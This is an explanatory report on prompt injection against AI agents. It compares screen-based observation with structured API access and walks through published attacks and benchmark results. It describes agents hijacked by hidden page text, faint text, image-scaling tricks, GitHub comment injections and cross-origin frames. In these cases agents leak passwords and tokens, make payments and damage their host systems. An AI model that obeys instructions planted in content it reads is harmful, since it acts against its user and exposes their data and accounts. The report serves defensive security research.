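# Prompt injection through screens and through structured API responses

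## Prompt injection and the two ways an agent reads software

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker hides instructions in content that the model reads, and the model follows them instead of the user's. The attack matters most for AI agents, programs in which a language model also takes actions, such as opening pages, sending mail, and changing files. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system that perceives its environment, keeps state over several turns, carries out plans, and changes its surroundings through tools or messages to other agents.

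An agent has to find out what state the software is in before it can change anything. It can read the interface made for people (screen access) or call an application programming interface (API) that returns named fields (structured access). This choice may affect how easily an attacker can take over the agent.

### The agent loop

An agent works in a cycle, often summarized as observe, decide, act. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025) breaks this cycle into five steps. The agent captures a screenshot, the state of a page or other data about its environment. It combines this with the user's task and its memory of earlier steps. The model reasons about what to do next and emits a command, such as a click or typed text, which a separate program executes. The agent then observes the effect.

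Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes a setup in which the model requests an action, the developer's application performs it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats without further input from the user until the model stops requesting actions. The application sends each result in a message with the user's role, labeled as a tool result. A screenshot of a stranger's web page therefore reaches the model in the same kind of message as the user's own request, distinguished only by that label.

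Most agents follow a design called ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, though some designs fix the plan before the agent reads anything. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* that a ReAct agent's later actions stay open until its observations come in, so the model reads untrusted content as it picks its next step. They note that the same is true of screenshots, page outlines and API responses. The loop therefore gives neither screens nor APIs a security advantage. Any difference has to come from what the observation contains or from what the rest of the system does with it.

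### One input for orders and data

A language model takes in one sequence of tokens, which are fragments of text or of an image, and predicts what comes next. In 2022, developers were building products on GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, by joining a fixed instruction, such as one to translate, to whatever text the user supplied. If the user's text contained its own instruction, GPT-3 followed that instruction instead of translating. Riley Goodside posted examples of this, and a day later, in September, the programmer Simon Willison named the attack prompt injection. Goodside had also tried a fixed instruction that warned the model about such tricks, but the attack still worked.

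Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, compared this with SQL injection, in which a program pastes user input into a database query and the database executes part of the input as a command. Programmers fixed that with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately, and Willison wanted the same for language models. He recorded two replies that are relevant to structured access. Niel Thiart pointed out that one OpenAI model already took "instruction" and "input" as separate parameters, and that attacks through the input still succeeded. Goodside suggested wrapping the untrusted text as a quoted string in JSON, the text format of named fields that most APIs return, but Brian Mastenbrook found an input that appeared to get round the quoting. Those models were far weaker than today's, so these failures are weak evidence about current systems. They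 do show that putting untrusted text in its own field was already a proposed defence when the attack was named. By April 2023 Willison thought parameterised prompts would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current architecture.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts language models with databases. A database engine performs instructions and stores data, and a parameterised query guarantees that it will never treat one as the other. A language model has no such separation because it only predicts the next token. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate adds hidden text telling it to approve the application, which the model treats as a command. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the security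 term for a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. He advises reducing the likelihood and damage of attacks, since a complete cure may never come. WebMCP is a Chrome feature that lets websites offer structured tools to agents. In its security guidance for WebMCP, Google (2026) likewise states that instructions and user data form a single sequence and that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model.

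Developers do mark up that sequence, with tags that mark which text comes from the user, which from a tool and which from the model's own earlier reasoning. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) examined the effect of these tags, using probes that estimate, token by token, which source the model attributes a text to. Untagged text in the style of a model's private reasoning scored 83% on the probe for reasoning. It still scored 85% when tagged as the user's, so the style determined the result and the tags had little effect. A command in a tool's output that is phrased the way a user would phrase it exploits the same weakness. The probes measure how a model represents a text, not whether it obeys, but they do suggest why labels alone give poor protection against prompt injection.

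### Indirect injection and the threat model

In Goodside's examples, the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) argued in *Not what you've signed up for* that when an application fetches outside material, an attacker can plant instructions in that material and reach other people's sessions without any access to them. They called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and test applications of their own. The attacker can leave the text on a public page or in a code repository for an application to retrieve, or send it, for instance by email to someone whose assistant reads their mail. In the Bing sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, text on a page affected the model even when the person viewing the page could not see it. Greshake and colleagues compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code,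 because the text could control whether and how the model called other APIs.

With agents the indirect form is the one to worry about, as users have little reason to attack their own assistants. The threat model, meaning the assumptions about what an attacker can do, is simple to state. The attacker controls some of the content the agent reads, and controls neither the user's request nor the model. Jones and colleagues allow their attacker to write web pages, linked files, interface elements and tool outputs such as error messages and file listings. Chow and colleagues assume less: the attacker is a third party, such as a commenter, a reviewer, a seller or an advertiser, and the operator of the website is honest. Their version suits a comparison of the two routes better, because a dishonest operator could corrupt the screen and the API alike. (It happens that operators are a real concern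 too. Google warns of sites that hide instructions in the descriptions of the tools they offer.)

Attacker-writable content is anything the agent reads that someone other than the user, the developer or the service could have written. Chow and colleagues treat it as untrusted no matter how the agent fetches it.

They also distinguish two kinds of harm. In control-flow hijacking, the agent does something the user never asked for, such as opening a settings page and sending private data to a stranger. In outcome manipulation, the agent does its assigned task but gets a bad result. A forged invoice with a false total could cause outcome manipulation without containing any instructions, so no defence against injected instructions would catch it.

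### Four forms of observation

The simplest way for an agent to read software is through screenshots. Anthropic's computer use tool works only through screenshots and coordinates. The model receives a picture of the desktop and returns the pixel position to click.

Page source, or text extracted from it, gives the agent the words on a page but not an image of it. Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, made for tasks that stay inside web pages, has a function that returns a page's visible text with the main article first.

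The same tool can also return an accessibility tree, a text outline of the buttons, links, labels and other elements that a browser or operating system provides for screen readers and similar software. Each line gives an element's type, label and reference, such as a link labelled "Getting started" with the reference 2. The model can click an element by naming its reference. A tree often uses fewer tokens than a screenshot, but it frequently has no useful entry for drawn graphics, embedded video or frames from other sites. For those, the model uses the screenshot instead.

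The last form is the tool result. The agent calls a function with named arguments and gets named fields back, usually as JSON.

Screenshots, page text and accessibility trees all count as screen access, since they describe an interface built for people. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) also groups accessibility trees with graphical user interfaces (GUIs). *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) does the same, and treats the command line as a separate category. Access is structured when the service has fixed what each field means. A label in an accessibility tree, by contrast, holds whatever the page's author or a visitor to the page put there. Using JSON does not by itself make access structured, since Anthropic's interface also sends screenshots and page outlines to the model wrapped in JSON.

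Many current agents mix these forms. Anthropic expects its model to switch between tree and screenshot as the page requires. OpenAI's developer guide to computer use recommends having its GPT-6 Astra model write short programs that operate the interface and may return text, images or both. An agent may also not use a structured route when one is available. In *Screenshots or Tools?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a small reasoning model both screenshots and text tools on 309 desktop tasks. Tools could have helped with 230 of them, but the model called one on 55. Its context held both the last four screenshots and the text of earlier tool results.

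Some tools that look like APIs operate the screen underneath. Zhang and colleagues describe wrappers that turn a sequence of clicks into a single function call, and Chow and colleagues built such functions themselves where the websites in their tests had no suitable API. It is often more accurate to describe a single step as using the screen or an API than to describe the whole agent that way.

### One mailbox, read twice

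Suppose a user asks an agent how much is due on this month's invoice from a supplier, Norvale Paper. The agent opens the user's webmail and takes a screenshot, which shows:

- a message list, with the sender, the subject and the first few words of some twenty emails;
- a preview pane, where the email from Norvale is open and the amount stands in its third line;
- an advertisement above the list;
- a notification in the corner from a chat program, with a name and the start of a message.

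The task needs one number from the preview pane. All the rest arrives in the same image.

On the structured route the agent calls a function that searches the mailbox for the invoice, and receives this:

```json
{
  "id": "msg_20714",
  "sender": "billing@norvale-paper.example",
  "date": "2026-12-01",
  "subject": "Your December invoice",
  "body": "Dear customer, thank you for your order. The amount due is 1,840.00 ...",
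  "amount": 1840.00
}
```

The API response omits the advertisement, the chat message and the other emails. It has two kinds of field. `amount` and `date` are typed fields, whose values must fit a fixed form such as a number or a date. `subject` and `body` are free-text fields, which can hold any string. An email does not ordinarily come with an `amount`, so some service, perhaps an invoicing add-on, must have worked it out from the message. An attacker who wants this agent to forward the user's mail has to get a sentence into one of the two views.

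### The claim that structured access is safer

Until recently, the choice between screen and API depended largely on capability. Zhang and colleagues judged in 2025 that agents working through the screen were slower and more prone to error. That gap has narrowed. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) compared the two interfaces in four competitions, using the same model, inputs and software operations. The scores were within four points of each other on a 100-point scale, and the screen scored higher in two competitions. With performance this close, security matters more to the choice.

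Zhang and colleagues also rate API agents as the more secure kind. Their reason is that a developer can give each API function its own authentication, access rules and rate limits, while an agent let loose on a screen may press something destructive. This is a sound point about what an agent is able to do. It limits the damage once an injection has worked, and leaves open whether the injection works in the first place. The stronger claim, that structured access is safer against injected instructions, needs four further premises:

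1. Less attacker-writable content gets in. A request for one invoice returns one record, while a screenshot takes in whatever happens to be on display.
2. The agent can know where the content came from. A record of who or what a piece of data came from is its provenance, and both Jones and colleagues and *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) name its absence as a basic weakness of agents that read screens.
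3. The system can keep data from acting as instructions. The full version of this is instruction–data separation, a guarantee that content read as data cannot change what the agent has been told to do.
4. Measured attack success is lower. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the agent carries out the injected instruction; Chow and colleagues, for one, report 25.5% for an agent with only a browser and 16.2% for one that also had APIs.

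The sections that follow test each premise separately.

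## How much attacker-written content reaches the model through each route

Attack surface here means the attacker-writable content that enters the model's input. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026), a benchmark for agents on a live machine, defines the term similarly, as the untrusted channels through which such content can get in. Its examples include API responses, emails and web pages. It scores success separately, counting an attack only if the injected text affected what the agent did and the agent achieved the attacker's goal.

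The size of the attack surface is also different from the damage a successful attack can do. An agent that reads one stranger's email and can transfer money has a smaller surface than one that reads a thousand forum posts and can only write summaries, but an attack on it can do more damage. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* gives surface and potential damage as two separate reasons why browsing is risky. Every page, embedded document, advertisement and script may contain an injection, and a browser agent can take many kinds of action that an attacker could exploit. Only the first reason is relevant to the premise that structured access lets in less attacker-writable content.

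### Counting the mailbox

In the mailbox example, the agent has to find the amount due on Norvale Paper's invoice. The table below counts the strings in which an outsider could have written an instruction. The count assumes that the twenty emails in the list all have different senders, and it includes the sender and subject of the open email only once.

| | Screenshot | Extracted page text | Accessibility tree | JSON record | JSON with sender, date and amount only |
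|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senders | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Subjects | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Opening words in the list | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Body of the open email | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Advertisement | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chat notification (name and message) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Strings** | **64** | **61 or 62** | **61 or 62** | **3** | **1** |
| **Outsiders who could have written them** | **22** | **20 or 21** | **20 or 21** | **1** | **1** |

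Page text and the page's accessibility tree omit the chat notification because it belongs to another program, though a tree of the whole desktop could include it. They may also omit the advertisement, because advertisements often load in a frame, a separate document displayed inside the page, and both forms often skip frames from other sites. But both give the model all of Norvale's email, while the screenshot shows only what fits in the preview pane.

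The JSON record brings the largest drop in attacker-written content, and the number of possible authors matters more than the number of strings. An attacker only has to send the user an email recent enough to be in the list for it to appear in the screenshot. An email reaches the record only if it comes up in a search for Norvale's invoice. That is harder to arrange, but still possible because a stranger can write the supplier's name in a subject line.

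If the agent requests only the sender, date and amount, it doesn't receive the subject or body. An outsider still influences the date and amount, and could forge the amount, but neither field has room for an instruction. The sender's address is less clear, because its format is restricted but its owner chose it, and several words joined by hyphens will fit. If the service returned the supplier's customer number instead, the response would contain no attacker-written words. Some program still has to read the email to find the amount. If the invoicing add-on uses a language model for that, the injection reaches the add-on's model, and the agent receives only a number.

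Real screens also contain a lot of outsiders' text. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) hand-labelled 160 screen captures from 18 web domains and 13 desktop applications. They treated an item as untrusted if anyone other than the site's operator could change what it displayed, so timestamps counted as well as posts. Of 20,744 visible items, 8,515 (41%) were untrusted. About a quarter of these were bounded values, such as prices and dates, which cannot express an injection. The other 6,467, or about forty per capture, could. Seip and colleagues used the captures to test a labelling method, so these figures are only a rough guide to screens in general. They also warn that several bounded values in one row or column could together form free text, so a response made up of many short fields is less safe than each field looks on its own.

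These counts are for one observation, and a task usually takes several. An agent working through the screen may pass through a home page, an inbox and a search page before it reaches the invoice, and the model reads more content on each page. A single API call may replace all of these page views.

### What each form of observation lets through

A browser receives a page's source, works out its structure, applies style rules for colour, size and position, and draws the result. The forms of observation capture the page at different stages, so they omit different information.

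Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, tested this with a fake council page about bin collections. The page contained six instructions addressed to AI assistants:

- one in an HTML comment, a note in the source that browsers never display;
- one in a block that the style rules switched off;
- one in white text on a white background;
- one in an image's alt text, the description that screen readers speak;
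- one in a one-pixel element marked as hidden from screen readers;
- one in an ordinary visible note.

Text extraction dropped the HTML comment and the alt text and passed on the other four. Saxton did not test the other forms, but how browsers work gives the likely results. A screenshot would contain only the visible note. An accessibility tree would normally contain three of the six: the visible note, the white text and the alt text. The page source contains all six. (The model followed none of the four instructions it received, so in this case a larger surface did no harm.)

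The next table extends this to other kinds of content. It describes common tools, but there are exceptions. For example, an extractor that runs inside a browser can check the page's styles and return only the text that the browser draws.

| Content | Screenshot | Extracted text | Accessibility tree | Page source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement in a frame from another site | yes | usually not | often not | no |
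| Visitors' comments | those in view | all that have loaded | all that have loaded | those in the original page |
| Alt text | no | usually not | yes | yes |
| HTML comments | no | no | no | yes |
| Elements that style rules switch off | no | often | no | yes |
| Text in almost the background colour | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Text behind another element | no | yes | usually | yes |
| Text inside an image | yes | no | no | no |

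An API response has no column because its contents depend on the service. It might contain none of these, or nearly all of them if one field holds the page source.

A single screenshot of a long page can contain fewer comments than the extracted text because it shows only what fits in the window. This advantage disappears if the agent has to scroll to find what it needs. An agent's designer can also leave content out deliberately. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) note that Google's agent design for Chrome withholds frames from sites unrelated to the user's task, which removes many advertisements. They also found that untrusted content sits in a limited number of places. On GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit, 15 to 30 selectors per site (patterns that pick out parts of a page) covered all of it.

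Outsiders' text easily gets into the accessibility tree, even though the tree looks tidier than the web page's HTML. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes a form field that took more than a hundred lines of HTML but only a few lines in the tree. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) prints the tree of a forum page with an injection in it. The post's title appears there as the page name, a heading and a link label, and inside several web addresses. The title has the same format as the forum's own labels, such as "Home" and "Log in".

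The tree can also differ from what is on the screen. *Building Browser Agents* notes that the tree may not correctly show when one element covers another, so text behind a dialog can still reach the model. Seip and colleagues point out that a page's code can remove visible text from the tree. It can also add labels that exist only in the tree, and earlier researchers have used such labels to deliver attacks.

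### Hidden text and faint text

An attacker can hide text from the user and still get it to the model, but the method depends on whether the agent reads screenshots or extracted text. Text that the browser never draws cannot appear in a screenshot, but a text extractor may pass it to the model. Faint text, or text inside a picture, can reach the model through a screenshot without the user noticing it. A text extractor also picks up faint text if it is ordinary page text, but misses words that are part of a picture.

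Two disclosures by Brave show both kinds of attack on the same product, Perplexity's AI browser Comet. Brave makes a competing browser, but both disclosures describe the attacks in detail and give the dates they were reported to Perplexity. In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib reported in *Agentic Browser Security* that when a user asked for a summary of a page, Comet passed part of the page's content to its model without separating it from the user's request. An attacker who controlled a site could hide instructions in white text on a white background or in HTML comments. The demonstration hid them behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment, which requires no control over the site. When the user asked for a summary, the assistant looked up the user's email address, fetched a one-time password from their Gmail and posted both as a reply to the comment, which was enough for the attacker to take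 over the user's Perplexity account.

Perplexity's first fix, two days after Brave's report in July, was incomplete. A later test suggested the problem was gone, but after publication Brave found that it remained and reported it again.

The October disclosure concerned Comet's screenshot feature, which let users capture part of a page and ask questions about the picture. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib put faint light-blue instructions on a yellow background, and Comet read and acted on them. They suspected that the browser ran text recognition on the picture first, but could not confirm this because Comet's code is not public. A filter that checks a page's text would not have caught this attack if the words existed only as pixels.

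The same post describes Fellou, another AI browser, which showed some resistance to hidden instructions but followed visible ones. The user only had to ask it to open the attacker's page. Faint or hidden text keeps a person from noticing the attack, so visible text is enough when an agent works unattended.

*Mind the Web* (2025) observes that reading both the page structure and the screenshot makes an agent more flexible and gives an attacker more channels. Such an agent is exposed to everything that either form lets through. It could treat text that appears in only one form as suspicious, but this would also flag harmless text that is common on ordinary pages, including alt text, text in closed menus and words in logos.

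### Text that appears when an image shrinks

Many systems also shrink large images before passing them to the model, computing each new pixel from a group of old ones. In bicubic scaling, a common method, the group has sixteen pixels, and some count more than others. An attacker who knows the method can adjust the pixels that count most so that the full-size image looks harmless but the shrunken one contains readable text.

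Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes successful attacks of this kind on Google's Gemini command-line tool, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant and Genspark, among others. The researchers first gave each system test images, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, to work out which scaling method it used. In the attack on the command-line tool, hidden text in a picture the user uploaded made the model send data from the user's calendar to the attacker. The harm also depended on the tool's settings, which allowed connected tools to run without confirmation. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them or, if they are shrunk, showing users the picture that the model will receive.

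An uploaded file reaches the scaling step exactly as the attacker made it. A screenshot is harder to exploit because the attacker has to predict both how the browser will draw the picture, including its size and the content next to it, and how the agent's software will then shrink the whole screen.

In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured how much an image must shrink before a model can read an instruction hidden in it. They generated 300 textured images with hidden instructions and showed them to four models at 512 by 512 pixels and at smaller sizes. An attack succeeded if the model could report the instruction from the small version but not from the large one. The average success rate was 58.75% at 64 by 64 pixels, 17.68% at 128, 6.85% at 224 and 5.60% at 336. The 64-pixel result has little bearing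 on ordinary screenshots, because an agent could hardly operate a desktop from an image that small. The researchers also placed the images on web pages and tested two agents. One agent noticed the hidden instruction in 68% of cases and the other in 30%, but both took a relevant harmful action only about 4% of the time. In the baseline condition, they noticed an instruction in 37% and 13% of cases and took such an action about 2% of the time. The images depend on heavy shrinking in general and not on one system's scaling method, so the results don't rule out a better attack by someone who knows the method.

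### Injections on live websites

Researchers have only recently measured how often people use these channels. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web pages, about half of the October 2025 edition of the public archive Common Crawl, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They then reviewed the 27,860 matches, partly in groups, to remove tutorials and articles about prompt injection. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Two search engines for internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387.

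About 70% of the injections were in places that browsers never display: comments, metadata, the headers a server sends before the page, and JSON-LD, a machine-readable description sites provide for search engines. Khodayari and colleagues then loaded the pages where the injection was part of the ordinary page content. Styling hid 2,703 of those injections, and only 236 were visible. On these figures, an agent that relied on screenshots would miss nearly all the injections now on the web.

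That is probably a little too favourable to screenshots, because the survey classed text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the usual minimum for accessible design. Pale grey text that most people can read falls below that ratio, and so does the kind of faint text that Brave used against Comet. Colour or contrast helped hide the text in 2,397 cases, and a screenshot would show some of them. An agent that scrolls might also see some of the 1,802 that lay outside the visible window.

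In the survey's Common Crawl data, site operators inserted 80.6% of the injections. Another 17.6% were in content that others had supplied to the site, such as job postings, and 1.8% were in comments and other user contributions. The threat model here assumes an honest operator, so only the last two groups count, about 2,300 injections. Most ways of hiding an injection require control of the page's code, which commenters and reviewers seldom have. Most of the injections also differ in purpose from the attacks described so far. Many try to disrupt or identify automated scrapers or forbid them to reuse the content, and only 13 of the 15,387 try to extract data.

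In April 2026, Google published a scan of several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages. Its researchers matched phrases, used a Gemini model to assess the matches, and reviewed the remainder by hand. They found mainly pranks, attempts to influence AI summaries or search rankings, and attempts to keep AI agents away. The few attempts at theft or destruction were crude. Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute number, so the rise may be from a very small base. Neither survey covers most social media or pages behind a login, where personal agents do much of their reading.

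More deliberate attacks have since appeared. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports on two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. In both, the attackers pushed their sites up the search results and hid instructions off-screen or in JSON-LD. One site posed as the documentation of a Python library and told coding agents to buy a three-dollar licence key with cryptocurrency. When Zscaler ran its own agent on the site with 26 models, four made the payment.

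### Where the API lets in as much as the screen, or more

In the mailbox example, structured access limits how much attacker-written content reaches the model because the call requests only one record and a few fields. Not every API call is this narrow, and two extreme cases show how much that matters.

Suppose an agent uses a railway ticket machine whose operator wrote every label and price on the screen, and no outsider can add anything. A screenshot then contains no attacker-written content, so an API could not reduce the amount further. Some websites come close to this, which is why Seip and colleagues let their agent read official documentation directly. An advertising panel on the ticket machine would be enough to let in outside content. A bank's website can also contain text from outsiders, because anyone who sends the user a payment can usually write a reference that appears on the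 statement.

Some structured API responses expose the model to more attacker-written content than a screenshot would. For example, a function may fetch a web page and return its source in a JSON field. That field contains everything in the source, including comments and invisible elements, so it includes much of the hidden attacker text that a screenshot would not show.

A route can carry more attacker-written content without being more dangerous. Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models the same 100 injected pages in four forms and asked for a summary. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of trials with extracted text, 1.1% with HTML, 1.1% with a structural snapshot of the rendered page and 0.2% with the raw server response. They suggest that markup reveals that an instruction was hidden, while extraction makes it look like part of the article. But the raw response was so long that 25.8%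 of those trials ended in errors, so its rate is low partly because some models produced no usable summary.

GitHub, the site where programmers share code, is a more realistic example. Its API returns an issue (a bug report or request) with a separate field for each part. The body arrives as the author typed it, in a format called Markdown, which allows HTML comments. The website never displays these comments, but an agent that reads the body through the API receives them.

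Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, measured how people use this gap. They collected every public issue and proposed code change created on GitHub from June to September 2026, and added older items and comments from an archive, for a total of 142.7 million. Their software extracted the HTML comments, two language models classified them, and the researchers reviewed the remaining cases by hand. Hidden text appeared in 3.4% of items, but it addressed AI agents in only 2,281, or 16 per million. Two thirds of those were notes from projects to their own agents, and 43 were attacks. On GitHub, unlike on the open web, outsiders can write hidden text directly into someone else's project. More than half of the attacks targeted an agent that the project's maintainers used to sort issues, review code or run automated checks. One of them looked on the website like an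 ordinary bug report about Google's Gemini command-line tool, but contained hidden instructions for the project's agent to expose an access token.

The study counts only hidden text, so it leaves out injections in plain view. It also suggests that the web surveys undercount. When Nakibly and Babo tried phrase matching on a month of GitHub data, 116 of 123 candidates were false alarms, and the method missed injections in other wording or other languages.

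When the 43 attacks were replayed against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. After HTML comments were removed from the input, no model carried out any. With that filter, the API lets in no more hidden text than the website does, although a stranger can still write anything in the visible part of the issue body. An agent that only has to count open issues could leave the body out of its request.

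## Content from unrelated applications on a desktop agent's screen

The mailbox screenshot contained a notification from a chat program, though the task concerned a single email. A screenshot of a whole desktop includes whatever else is open, such as a chat window, a half-read document or the titles of other browser tabs, whereas a tool call to the mail service returns only mail. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* warns users that Claude can see anything visible on the screen and advises them to close sensitive files first. That advice is about privacy, but anyone who can write text in one of those windows can also put instructions in front of the model.

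Notifications are a special case because the sender chooses when they appear and the user doesn't have to open anything. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Multimodal Agents Against Active Environmental Injection Attacks*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) sent Android agents text messages claiming that the task was already finished while the agents worked on 61 easy tasks. The attack misled agents in up to 93% of tasks when the researchers also timed messages to arrive while the model was still thinking, so that it acted on an outdated view of the screen. The models were GPT-4o and others of its generation, so the rate is a poor guide to current ones. Being misled also did not always stop an agent from completing the task. One agent was misled in 81% of tasks, but its completion rate fell by only one percentage point.

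Phones are more exposed than laptops to prompt injection through notifications. Chen and colleagues found that notifications covered 13.4% of a phone's screen and 1.2% of a laptop's, though a collapsed Android notification shows only about 40 characters. The notification text also appeared in the accessibility tree, so an agent that reads the tree instead of a screenshot still receives it.

Desktop agents have the same timing problem. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) measured an average of 6.5 seconds between an agent's screenshot and its next action, which is long enough for a new window to cover the button the agent was about to click. The attacks in that paper came from a program already running on the computer, so they required more access than a stranger who knows only the user's phone number would have.

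An attacker whose message appears in an unrelated window is at a disadvantage because they usually don't know what the agent is doing. Seip and colleagues group attack tests by how closely the planted text is tied to the user's task. In the loosest group, the text is separate from what the user asked about. In a more closely tied group, the agent has to read the text to do its job, and the text presents the harmful action as a necessary first step. Most notifications would fall in the loosest group, and a current model can probably ignore them more easily than text tied to the task, though there is little direct evidence for desktops.

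### The same-origin policy

Browsers have long had a rule against this kind of mixing, the same-origin policy. It stops a script on one site from reading data from another, even if both are open at once or one page displays the other in a frame. Without it, any site could read the webmail open in another tab. An origin is the combination of scheme (HTTP or HTTPS), host name and port number, so the HTTP and HTTPS versions of a page have different origins.

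The browser's same-origin policy restricts scripts but not the user. A person may copy an account number from a bank's page into a form on another site, because browsers are designed on the assumption that the user intends such actions. An agent that reads the screen and types has much the same freedom as the user. If text on a page can steer the agent, it can make the agent copy data from another site, which the policy would stop a script on that page from doing.

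*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) concludes that in agentic browsers, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (Trail of Bits, 2026) reports working attacks on unnamed products and recommends extending the policy to cover agents.

### The University of Washington study

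Roesner and Kohlbrenner, both at the University of Washington, tested seven browsers with built-in or added agents in late January and early February 2026:

- Brave Leo AI
- ChatGPT Atlas, with and without its Agent Mode
- Chrome with Gemini
- Claude for Chrome, which is an extension
- Microsoft Edge with Copilot
- Firefox AI Mode
- Perplexity Comet

The researchers built small test sites on separate domains, some with a page from another domain in a frame. They asked each agent to summarise pages, read other tabs, fill in text boxes and follow a page's instructions. They did not try to write sophisticated injections.

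Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet read frames from other origins. The other agents, including Atlas without Agent Mode, did not seem to receive any frames, even from the same site. Atlas and Claude for Chrome missed any text below the visible part of the frame, so they apparently got the other site's content only from a screenshot. The browser keeps the two sites separate in memory but draws them side by side, so a screenshot captures both.

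The attack succeeded only on Atlas. In one version, the outer page stole content from a frame inside it. This is harder to use in practice, because sites with private data often refuse to load inside other sites. The other version, in which the frame stole content from the page around it, is more worrying because an advertisement in a frame could take text from the user's webmail.

The other three agents could also read across origins and type into forms, but they declined the simple instructions that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tried. So four browsers lacked the barrier, and the researchers exploited one of them. Claude for Chrome could also run JavaScript inside a frame from another site, which the researchers showed by asking it directly, without an injection.

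Edge was the only browser whose agent freely read several tabs from different sites, but it could not act on pages, which would have made it harder to send anything out through an injection. Comet mixed content from different sites through its memory. When asked which animals a fictional Alice liked, it combined answers from pages the researchers had visited earlier. A hostile page could put false information into such a memory without giving the agent any instruction.

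The researchers reported their findings to all the vendors more than 60 days before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent what the paper calls thoughtful responses. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection, although the paper describes the Atlas attack as a full proof of concept. Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not replied when the paper was published. A later University of Washington news report lists Perplexity among those that declined.

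Declining a simple instruction proved to be weak protection. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had agents handle private data on one page, such as an email account or a pharmacy order, and then visit a second page that contained a hand-written injection. An attack counted as successful only if the agent wrote exactly the targeted data into the second page. Atlas, running GPT-5.5, did so in 99 of 150 runs, and Comet, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 92 of 150. Without Google Forms, where the attacker owned the whole form, the counts were 70 and 64 out of 120, still more than half, on four sites where an outsider can post. The pages were mostly synthetic, and each combination of sites got only three runs.

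The two pages did not have to be open together, because the history kept what the agent had read on the first page in the model's input when it reached the second. Wang and colleagues saw no leaks between separately visited pages when they removed the injection.

### From a web page to the operating system

A browser also keeps websites away from the user's files, and a desktop agent can bypass that barrier too. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025; updated March 2026) tests whether text on a website can lead an agent to damage the computer it runs on. The test environment is an Ubuntu virtual machine connected to private copies of three web applications: the file-sharing service ownCloud, a forum modelled on Reddit, and the chat program Rocket.Chat. The attacker can write only where an ordinary user could, for example in a forum comment or a shared file.

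The benchmark combines nine harmless tasks, such as installing a package with the help of a forum post, with 24 harmful goals, such as sending a private file to the attacker, deleting a system folder or stopping a service. Each pair has four variants, since the user's request can be vague or specific and the injection can use ordinary language or code. This gives 864 cases. In the main test, the agent starts on the page with the injection and gets three tries, and the attack counts as successful if it works in any of them. A program checks the state of the machine afterwards.

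Liao and colleagues ran the full set on GPT-4o, on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet with and without Anthropic's computer-use tools, and on Operator, OpenAI's agent at the time. They tested newer Claude models on only 50 cases, starting from the beginning of the task. They chose those cases for having the highest success rates in the main test, so the two sets of figures are not comparable. In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team published new results on the benchmark in *Qwen-CUA* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which tested four models using only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard.

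| Test | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues, 864 cases | GPT-4o | 66.2% |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with computer-use tools | 42.9% |
| | Operator, with a user who approves everything | 30.9% |
| | Operator, with an attentive user | 7.6% |
| Liao and colleagues, 50 high-risk cases | Claude Opus 4.5 | 83% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% |
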